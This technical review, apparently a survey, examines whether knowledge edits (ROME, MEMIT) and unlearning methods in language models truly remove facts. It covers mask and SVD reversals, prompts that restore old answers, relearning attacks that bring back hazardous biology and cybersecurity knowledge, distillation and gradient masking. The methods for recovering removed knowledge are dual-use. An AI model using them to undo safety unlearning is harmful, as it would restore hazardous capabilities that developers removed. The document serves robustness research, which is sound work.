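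One way to detect a separately stored answer is to swap the bridge entity inside the unedited model. If replacing the internal state for Italy with that for France changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the model computes the answer from the bridge. The answer changed accordingly when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Restricting a benchmark to questions that pass this test would exclude most answers that an edit leaves unchanged because the model has memorized them.

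Because models can be weak at two-step recall, tests that combine an edited fact with another fact need a control without any editing. If a model can't combine two ordinary facts that no text states together, its failure to combine an edited fact with another one is weak evidence about the edit. The 20% that Balesni and colleagues measured suggests that performance may be low even without editing, though their model and questions differed from those in MQuAKE.

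When the model writes out the steps, each fact gets its own pass through the network, so the model doesn't have to recall two facts in a single pass or find them in the order of the layers. In MQuAKE, this raised GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%, only half of what it achieved with written steps before editing. Some of the failure must therefore have another cause. For instance, an edited fact may be harder to recall in the middle of a longer answer than in reply to a direct question.

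If edits fail on multi-hop questions because they are made in too early a layer, they should fail more often when the edited fact is the second hop than when it is the first. For example, a question about the capital of the Colosseum's country never mentions Italy, so a new capital for Italy written into an early layer takes effect only if the model has retrieved "Italy" by that layer. In RippleEdits, ROME's scores for the two positions were almost identical (37.9% and 37.7%), which is evidence against this explanation. But the models could write up to 20 tokens, enough to name the bridge entity (Italy in this example) before answering.

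*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sets up a more direct test in GPT-J by varying the edited layer and the number of redundant edits. The edited fact is at the first hop in 240 questions and at the second in 359. If later or repeated edits helped mainly at the second hop, the layer would be the likely cause. Copying later states back into earlier layers of an edited model, as Biran and colleagues did with unedited models, would test the same idea without changing more weights.

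Storing facts in the right order across layers may not be enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts of their invented pairs into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model's answers to two-hop questions stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of the individual facts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that order matters when both facts are firmly learned.

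## Editing experiments: whether a weight edit overwrites a fact or hides it

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, and the model then gives the new answer almost every time. This is puzzling if a model stores a fact across many layers and can retrieve it by more than one route, because the edit leaves the other layers unchanged. The edit may overwrite the fact, which would require the edited layer to hold the only copy. It may outweigh the fact by adding a stronger signal for the new answer without lowering the old answer's score. Or it may block the fact by disrupting a stage that every route needs, so that the old answer stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output.

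These invented logits show what each explanation predicts for an edit that moves the Colosseum to France:

| | Italy | Spain | France | "Italy" in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 8 | 5 | 5 | Present |
| Outvoted | 8 | 5 | 12 | Present |
| Blocked | 5 | 5 | 12 | Present |
| Overwritten | 5 | 5 | 12 | Gone |

If the edit outvotes the old fact, the old answer keeps its lead over a third candidate, here Spain. If the edit blocks or overwrites the fact, that lead disappears. Blocking and overwriting produce the same output, so distinguishing them requires a further intervention in the network.

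Blocking would explain how an edit to one layer can change the model's answer even when another layer also stores the fact. Suppose layers 6 and 12 each hold a copy of the fact, and an editor rewrites layer 6. Layer 12 reads the subject's vector after layer 6 has altered it. If that vector no longer resembles the key for the Colosseum, the copy in layer 12 stays inactive.

An edit can also work through a part of a layer that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 3, and an experimenter patches in the activations for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values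 change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 5, although the third value is still the original input. The paper argues that a rank-one edit can use such a dormant direction in an MLP whether or not that MLP stores the fact.

This may be why tracing is a poor guide to editing. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the success of ROME edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hochman and colleagues' explanation, that an edit can succeed at any necessary step of recall, would also fit these results.

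### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a binary mask K, which sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero and keeps the rest:

Ŵ ⊙ K

Here ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 other edits from the same ten relations. The training rewarded the mask for ranking the old answer above the new one and for keeping the output close to the unedited model's. It also penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the layer's weights. These are the results on edits outside the training set:

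| Edit | Weights zeroed in the layer | Old answer beats new one | Top token matches unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. For MEMIT, the researchers masked only the last edited layer, and the changes in the other layers alone did not sustain most of the edits.

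Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts by making later attention layers attend too strongly to an exaggerated signal, which they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability averaged 0.87 after a ROME edit, whereas the old answer's had averaged 0.045 in the unedited model. The edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the new answer's logit, compared with 0.13 to the old answer's logit before the edit. Later attention layers also contributed more, and the mask largely removed both increases. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

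The results on unseen edits are good evidence that many edits depend on the same weights. They are weaker evidence that the old facts survive, because training pushed the mask towards old answers and the main score compares only two candidates. Meng and colleagues found that even unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the true attribute above the false one for only 78.1% of neighbouring subjects. The mask's 82% may therefore include some general preference for old answers. On ten relations absent from the training, the score was still 77% in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

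The match with the unedited model's top token is a better sign of recovery, since one particular token must rank above all others. But the low average of 0.045 suggests that the unedited model often didn't rank the old answer first, so some of these matches may not be recovered facts.

The evidence about attention can also be read another way. If an edit makes the subject's vector point more strongly to "France", the heads will contribute more to "France" even if they attend exactly as before. Outvoting would also produce a larger contribution to the new answer. After MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited MLPs contributed more to the old answer than they had before the edit, which doesn't look like suppression. In LLaMA-3.2, the new answer's average probability was only about 0.0002, so the evidence for an overwhelming signal comes mainly from GPT-2 XL.

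The drop from 98% to 38% shows that ROME relies on the masked weights, but 38% of edits still succeeded without them. Some of the drop may come from zeroing a tenth of the layer, and a random mask of the same size would help to measure how much. ROME edits also damaged GPT-2 XL more generally, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) from 17.8 to 44.5. The mask lowered it to 25.7, so part of what ROME edits have in common may be this damage. The damage can't fully explain why a mask reverses edits, since MEMIT edits raised perplexity only to 17.9 and a mask reversed most of them too.

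### What a reversal can recover

Even a perfect reversal would not prove that the network holds copies of the fact outside the edited layer. ROME adds the term (v − Wk) uᵀ to the original matrix W, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Subtracting that term restores W and any fact stored in it, so the old answer would return even if W had held the only copy.

Someone who has only the edited model can often remove most of the added term without knowing what it was. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the ROME update, with a similarity of 0.98. Dropping that piece restored the unedited model's next token for 87% of 310 edits. Dropping up to 15 pieces restored it for at most 95% in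 GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

This method doesn't train the model towards the old answers, so it avoids the main weakness of the mask. But removing the new answer didn't always restore the old behaviour. With 15 pieces dropped from Llama 3, the model gave the new answer in 6% of cases, the unedited model's answer in 80%, and neither in 14%.

A small calculation shows how the edited layer alone could supply the old answer. Suppose that the layer stores the fact as v_old kᵀ, as in the simplest associative memory, with k of length 1. Suppose also that dropping the largest piece makes the layer ignore exactly the part of its input that lies along u. For the key k, the layer's entry for the fact then returns

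(1 − c²) v_old

where c is the cosine of the angle between k and u. If c is 0.3, the layer returns 91% of the old value, and no other copy is needed. If the layer had stored the fact as v_old uᵀ instead, it would return nothing, and the old answer would have to come from elsewhere. The success of a reversal doesn't show which of these cases applies.

Reversals also show how far edits overlap in the weights. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some edits from a model and keep others. Instead of dropping the largest pieces whole, they trained gates that shrink individual entries within them. In one test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model kept its output for 74% of the edits meant to stay when they used the gates, and for 21% when they dropped whole pieces. Edits may therefore depend on some of the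 same weights, as the shared mask suggests, and still be partly separable when there are not too many of them.

Holmov and colleagues came closer to testing for the fact outside the edited layer. Without training a mask, they zeroed the weights that the edit had changed most. Zeroing 30% of the matrix this way made the old answer score higher than the new one in over 90% of cases. When they instead zeroed the largest weights of the edited matrix, getting a similar result took about 40% in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2. If weights follow a bell curve, the largest half accounts for about 93% of the sum of their squares, so little of what the layer had stored should remain. Restoring the same weights to their pre-edit values worked far less well than zeroing them. The old answer thus seems to return when the edited layer stops working properly, which suggests that other layers support it. But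 the score again compares only two answers, and a model can score "Italy" above "France" without recalling anything about the Colosseum.

A more direct experiment would replace the edited MLP's output at the subject's tokens with its average over many subjects, instead of repairing the layer. This would remove both the new value and the old one. If the model then ranked the old answer first among all tokens, the rest of the network would have to hold enough information to produce it. If the model gave neither answer, the layer might have held the only copy of the old fact or performed a step required by every route to the answer. Testing other facts about the same subject would help distinguish these cases, since losing a general step should make them harder to recall too.

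The researcher could look for the surviving information by repeating the test while also silencing other layers, or the attention heads in which Geva and colleagues found mappings from subjects to attributes. The patching method used to find alternative paths could show which remaining layers the model needs.

### Prompts that bring back the old answer

An edited model sometimes returns to the old answer without further changes to its weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes first. In the paper's example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but putting the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt brings back "Joe Biden".

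The researchers used three kinds of added text. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer:

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary about the old answer | 55% | 53% | 73% |
| Old answer repeated | 62% | 40% | 68% |
| Question containing the old answer | 38% | 37% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer, so these figures don't measure how often edits fail in ordinary use. The added text always names or describes the old answer, so the model may be copying from the prompt rather than recalling a stored fact.

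The paper's analysis of the network doesn't settle whether the edits overwrote the old fact or hid it. Certain late attention heads carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Zeroing these heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. But in the earlier layers, the new answer ranked above the old one at the subject's last token. The late heads could hold the old fact, or they could be copying its answer from the added text.

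A control with an unrelated wrong answer would help show whether the model is recalling the old fact or just copying a word it was given. After an edit that moves the Colosseum to France, a researcher could put "Italy" before the prompt in some cases and "Norway" in others. If the model repeated both equally often, copying would explain the result. If it repeated "Italy" much more often, the weights would probably still hold a trace of the old fact.

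### Edits that fade under further training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, such as web text and film reviews. They compared the edited facts with 100 others that the model had learned in pretraining. Editing lowered the share of pretrained facts that the model answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning left it there. The edited facts were generally less durable, even though the model gave the new answers probabilities above 99% before fine-tuning, compared with about 60% for the pretrained ones.

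The results also depended on which layers were trained. Fine-tuning the five layers centred on the edited one damaged ROME edits most, whereas the choice of layers hardly affected pretrained facts. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. They suggest that an edit is concentrated in one layer, while pretraining spreads a fact over several. Pretrained facts might also be more robust because the model learned them from many different phrasings.

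If the old fact remained intact behind the edit, one would expect it to return as the edit faded. In most cases it didn't. Wen and Zhang give the example of an edit that named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5:

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft (0.258), Nokia (0.201) |
| After the edit | Apple (0.992), Nokia (0.004) |
| After two rounds of fine-tuning | Intel (0.247), Nokia (0.147) |

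The paper concludes that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. This is the best evidence here that an edit does not leave the old fact fully intact. Fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the loss, since most pretrained facts survived the same training.

In this example, the edit raised "Apple" and also lowered the old answer, Microsoft, relative to Nokia. Raising only the logit of "Apple" would have left Microsoft slightly ahead of Nokia, but Microsoft's probability fell below 0.001, making Nokia at least four times as probable as Microsoft. A possible reason is that ROME's update includes the term −Wk uᵀ, which cancels the layer's old output for this subject. The search for the new value v may also have lowered the score of Microsoft, which was the leading competitor.

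Fine-tuning might weaken the push towards Apple faster than the push against Microsoft. Dropping the largest components of the matrix removes much of both, which could explain why it restores old answers more often than fine-tuning does. Copies of the old fact may still exist in other layers, but weakening the new answer isn't always enough to bring back the old one.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

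An edit can also harm facts it was not meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined this in a two-layer transformer trained on an invented world. The world has 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each of 24 relations leads from one entity to another between one and four steps away in one of the circles. After training, the model's internal vectors formed rings that matched these circles.

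The researchers then used ROME to replace correct answers with wrong ones at different distances along a circle. A change of one step lowered recall of facts from a second circle, which the editor was supposed to protect, by 1.9 percentage points. A change of two steps lowered it by 66.7 points, and a change of four steps by 75.4. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered it by about 22 points on average.

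To measure how far an edit distorted the rings, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all entities' vectors before and after it:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D and D′ are the tables of distances before and after the edit. Distortion explained 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy across corrective edits, and it was about 15 times as large for wrong answers four steps away as for those one step away. ROME's formula may explain this, because the edit shifts the output for every overlapping key in proportion to v − Wk, which tends to be longer when the new answer's vector is farther from the old one's.

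They found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct when they used MEMIT to change its answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". As the new answers moved from one to three months away from the correct ones, the ring formed by the months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined.

The losses in the small model probably overstate the harm one edit does to a language model, because each entity appears in 24 closely connected facts and the network has only two layers. In GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits lowered specificity by only 2.7 points. Still, the small-model experiment shows that an edit can damage other facts by distorting shared vectors, which may contribute to the failures in tests of an edit's consequences. So such damage is not evidence that the edit erased the old fact.

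## Deletion experiments: whether removed facts come back

An edit that places the Colosseum in France only has to make "France" score higher than "Italy". Deletion is harder because it has to remove every way the model can connect the Colosseum to Italy, including those it rarely uses.

Suppose that a model can retrieve a fact by four routes, any one of which is enough, and that a deletion method has a 90% chance of disabling each route, independently of the others. The chance that it disables all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so roughly a third of the deleted facts remain accessible. Reducing that share below 1% would require a chance of about 99.75% per route. Deletion is more likely to succeed if all the routes share an early step that a single change can block, but the fact becomes accessible again if anything undoes that change.

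A model gives the same answers whether a fact has been erased or only blocked from its output, so researchers change the weights further and check whether the fact comes back. Even if it doesn't, the model may still be able to infer it from other facts or recall it in another language.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict standard for deletion. Their example is a question that no one could answer by guessing: did the World Health Organization begin in 1948 or 1949? If a method has removed the answer, the resulting weights should not depend on which year is correct:

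I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer. Mutual information, I, is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

No one can compute this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test. They collected facts that give no help in guessing one another and divided them into two sets, T and V. They applied an unlearning method to both sets, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. The retraining can't teach the model the facts in V, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the information must still have been in its weights. The result is

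recovery rate = accuracy on V after unlearning and retraining / accuracy on V after retraining alone

They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on the unwanted facts and well on other text. RMU pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. One set of facts covered the years of major twentieth-century events, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, counting only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. With four options, it would be about 36% if the original model scored 70%.

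Two control experiments used random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to another model by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the facts were still in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. This recovery did not require a second copy of any birthday, so a high recovery rate is not evidence of redundant storage.

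When unlearning could change the whole model, recovery rates for the birthdays were below 35%, about chance level, after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. The rate was still high after RMU. Tests on recently taught facts, such as those in TOFU, may therefore overestimate how well a method deletes facts learned in pretraining.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts have been removed. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some of the facts (T) might not bring back the others (V).

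### Results for newer methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test with newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Sondej and Yang (2025) had proposed two of them in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. MLP breaking trains the MLPs to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones when the model reads unwanted facts. CIR filters out of each weight update the directions that many texts have in common. Xiao and colleagues added MCU, which removes the common directions from the training objective as well. The table shows accuracy on the dates of historical events, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

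| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other dates | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

RMU loses nearly all of its effect, while the full combination stays within six points of guessing and damages general knowledge less. On questions about hazardous biology, the full combination ended at 26.4%, compared with 49.8% for RMU and 64.0% for the original model.

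Removed facts can also return when a model is retrained only on other facts. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) removed facts about TOFU's invented authors from two Llama 3.2 models, then trained the models only on facts that unlearning should have left alone. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a score for reproducing the removed answers was 0.105 after unlearning with RMU and rose to 0.412 after retraining. A model that had never seen the answers scored 0.06. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 0.054 to 0.123.

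When the training also included the removed facts, the scores reached 0.742 and 0.755. The same training raised the scores of models that had never seen the facts to only 0.071 and 0.082. Learning the facts again therefore can't explain most of the recovery, and RMU must have left much of the information in place.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the retraining sentences affects how much removed information comes back. Sentences structured like the removed text brought back almost everything in one experiment, and had a much stronger effect than sentences structured like the test questions. Unlearning may therefore suppress the phrasing of the removed text as well as its facts.

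### Why training on other facts restores removed ones

Spare copies could explain these results, but so could a block that affects many facts at once. Sondej and Yang give the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening its link with France or by weakening what the model stores about capitals in general. Judging by the similarity of the weight updates, removing this fact also removed "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on the Madrid fact could then restore the general information about capitals and bring back the Paris fact.

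Xiao and colleagues estimated how quickly such repairs happen. They split the model's activations on the removed facts into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the first few. In a simplified model of training, retraining reverses about this share of the change along component k:

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c · T is 1, a component with variance 3 recovers 95% of its change, while one with variance 0.1 recovers only 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, measured recovery along the dominant components often exceeded 90%. As a check, the researchers removed the same number of middle or random components from the objective instead of the dominant ones. After retraining, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was about 37%, compared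 with 31.6% when they removed the dominant ones.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, saw erased knowledge return in networks small enough to interpret directly. Their two-layer networks learned to detect several groups of inputs, each standing for a concept. The researchers erased one group with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Training the networks on only the other groups then restored the erased one in 46% of runs. When they instead erased the group by subtracting the weight change that learning it would cause, it returned in 83% of runs.

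The groups shared no inputs, but the erasure had barely changed the direction of the weights. During training on the other groups, 96% to 100% of the weight movement was along the line of the change made by the erasure, whereas random movement would average about 42% for a group of four inputs. Training therefore seems to have reversed the erasure, with no need for a spare copy.

This doesn't rule out spare copies in language models. Retraining could restore a fact by strengthening a little-used route or by repairing a blocked one, and the recovery rate would be the same. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to compare the components that produce the answer before deletion with those that produce it after the fact returns.

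### A deleted fact after later deletions

Further deletions can also bring a fact back, as Schessl (2026) reported in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*. The method in this study estimates which part of each layer's weights responds to sentences about one concept and then removes much of that part. Schessl cut a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, then one about the Colosseum, then one about insulin. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability of each token in the Eiffel Tower answer, and the last column converts it back into a probability:

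| Stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 0.05 | 95% |
| Eiffel Tower cut | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| Colosseum also cut | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| Insulin also cut | 4.85 | 0.8% |

The later cuts made the answer almost 60 times as likely, but its probability stayed below 1%. The evidence is also limited to six concepts and three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, and each experiment was run only once. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose earlier, then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin cut. TinyLlama's loss on the fact was already high before the cuts and changed little.

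The cuts also did widespread damage to the smallest model. In a version of the experiment that computed all the cuts in advance, cutting the Colosseum fact raised the loss on the insulin fact from 2.2 to 15.2. Schessl does not report the loss on wrong answers to the Eiffel Tower question, such as "London". If "London" also became more likely, the model may have shifted towards city names in general without recalling the fact.

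The partial return came only after further changes to the weights, so it isn't self-repair, which happens within a single run. The loss of 8.91 that Schessl measured after the first cut already included any self-repair.

Overlapping weights are a more likely explanation. Suppose the keys for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower in an associative memory overlap by 0.3, and the Colosseum's entry lowers the score of "Paris" by 2 because Paris competes with Rome. Removing that entry raises the score of "Paris" by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 when the model processes text about the Eiffel Tower. If the entry had supported "Paris", removing it would have lowered the score.

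Schessl's tests of cutting order fit this explanation. Reversing the order of the Eiffel Tower and Louvre cuts changed the final weights by 81% to 100% of the size of the whole edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the Python programming language, the difference was 47% to 68%. The cuts covered every layer, so the fact can't have returned from a layer the first cut missed, although part of it may have remained in each layer. Anyone who needs a fact to stay deleted would have to retest for it after every later edit.

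### Removing facts from many layers

MLP breaking changes several layers, but accuracy on historical dates still returned to 51.5%. Adding CIR lowered this to 39.4% by changing which directions the method alters, not by covering more layers. This suggests that the spread of facts over layers is not the main obstacle to lasting deletion. Sondej and Yang got the best results in layers 6 to 12 of Llama's 32, using less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

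They attribute the improvement to selectivity. In 50 unlearning runs, the facts a run removed before the loss on other text had risen by 0.1% stayed removed after retraining, while facts it removed later usually came back. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or methods.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by setting weights to zero throughout the attention and MLP layers, choosing those that matter more for the unwanted facts than for the rest. A weight changes during training only if its input is active, so retraining on other text can't easily restore weights whose inputs are rarely active on that text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the score for the removed answers was still only 0.079 after retraining on other facts. However, the strongest version made the model much less useful in general, with a score of 0.384 compared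 with 0.596 for a model that had never seen the unwanted facts.

Across 30 unlearned models, a measure of selectivity was a better predictor of how much removed knowledge would return (rank correlation −0.78) than the total distance the weights had moved (−0.36). These results suggest that imprecise removal is a bigger obstacle to deletion than the number of layers involved.

### Distilling the model into fresh weights

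Another response is to copy a model's behaviour into new weights and discard the old ones. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing that a model can behave as if it lacks a capability that hasn't been deleted. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the English-only model.

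In practice, developers don't have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers. To save computation, the researchers also tried starting the student from damaged weights instead of random ones:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. A larger α destroys more of the old weights but requires more training to restore the model's useful abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The method needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data. A version that used less computation slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, perhaps because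 the researchers distilled it on too little text.

Distillation doesn't require anyone to know where a fact is stored, and a student that starts from random weights doesn't inherit the teacher's stored copies. It should therefore work whether a fact is spread over many layers or held in a single blocked copy, so its success is no evidence that spread is the obstacle to deletion. The student can still learn anything that the teacher's outputs reveal.

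Slow relearning may also mean that a distilled network is hard to train. In Kodama and colleagues' experiments with two-layer networks, distilled networks could learn the erased group when trained on examples of that group alone, but not when trained on data covering all the groups.

### Confining knowledge during training

Developers can also control where a model stores knowledge during training. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) controls which weights each training example can update. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for an unwanted subject. Text labelled as about that subject updates only their weights. For some of the other text, the reserved weights are set to zero during training, so the model learns to work without them. After training,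 developers set them to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 350 steps of further training to match an ordinary model's performance on biology, the same number as a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 50 steps. Training with the method took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

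The method also works when some labels are missing, because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly updates the reserved weights. In a model trained on English and Spanish, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left about as much knowledge of Spanish outside the reserved weights as normal training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would, which is 0.7% as many.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, using a separate removable module for each subject. For a fifth of the cost, a single training run approximated five models, each trained on data with different subjects filtered out. They measured prediction error rather than performance on practical tasks, and do not know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would weaken the separation.

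These results are the best evidence that the way ordinary models arrange knowledge makes deletion difficult. But the biology knowledge is still spread across every layer. Developers can remove it because they know which weights hold it and because the rest of the model has learned to work without them.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, came closer to removing single facts. Each MLP in their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates its own random selection of 100 neurons from the pool. To unlearn an article, they replaced its selection with that of the most similar article. The model then lost most facts found only in the unlearned article but kept those also found in other articles, much like a model retrained without it.

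This is useful for removing a source, but a widely known fact would survive. For example, many articles place the Colosseum in Italy, and the shared neurons probably store facts that appear in many sources. The pool neurons also have other uses, since each is selected for about 75,000 articles on average.

Confinement is less effective when it starts after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable parts to a trained model and used gradient masking to direct hazardous knowledge into them. With those parts removed, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge. Masking had kept new information out of the original weights but had not removed what they already held. Adding either of two mechanisms for moving existing knowledge changed the score little, to 65.9% with one and 70.2% with the other. Only masking combined with both mechanisms worked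 better.
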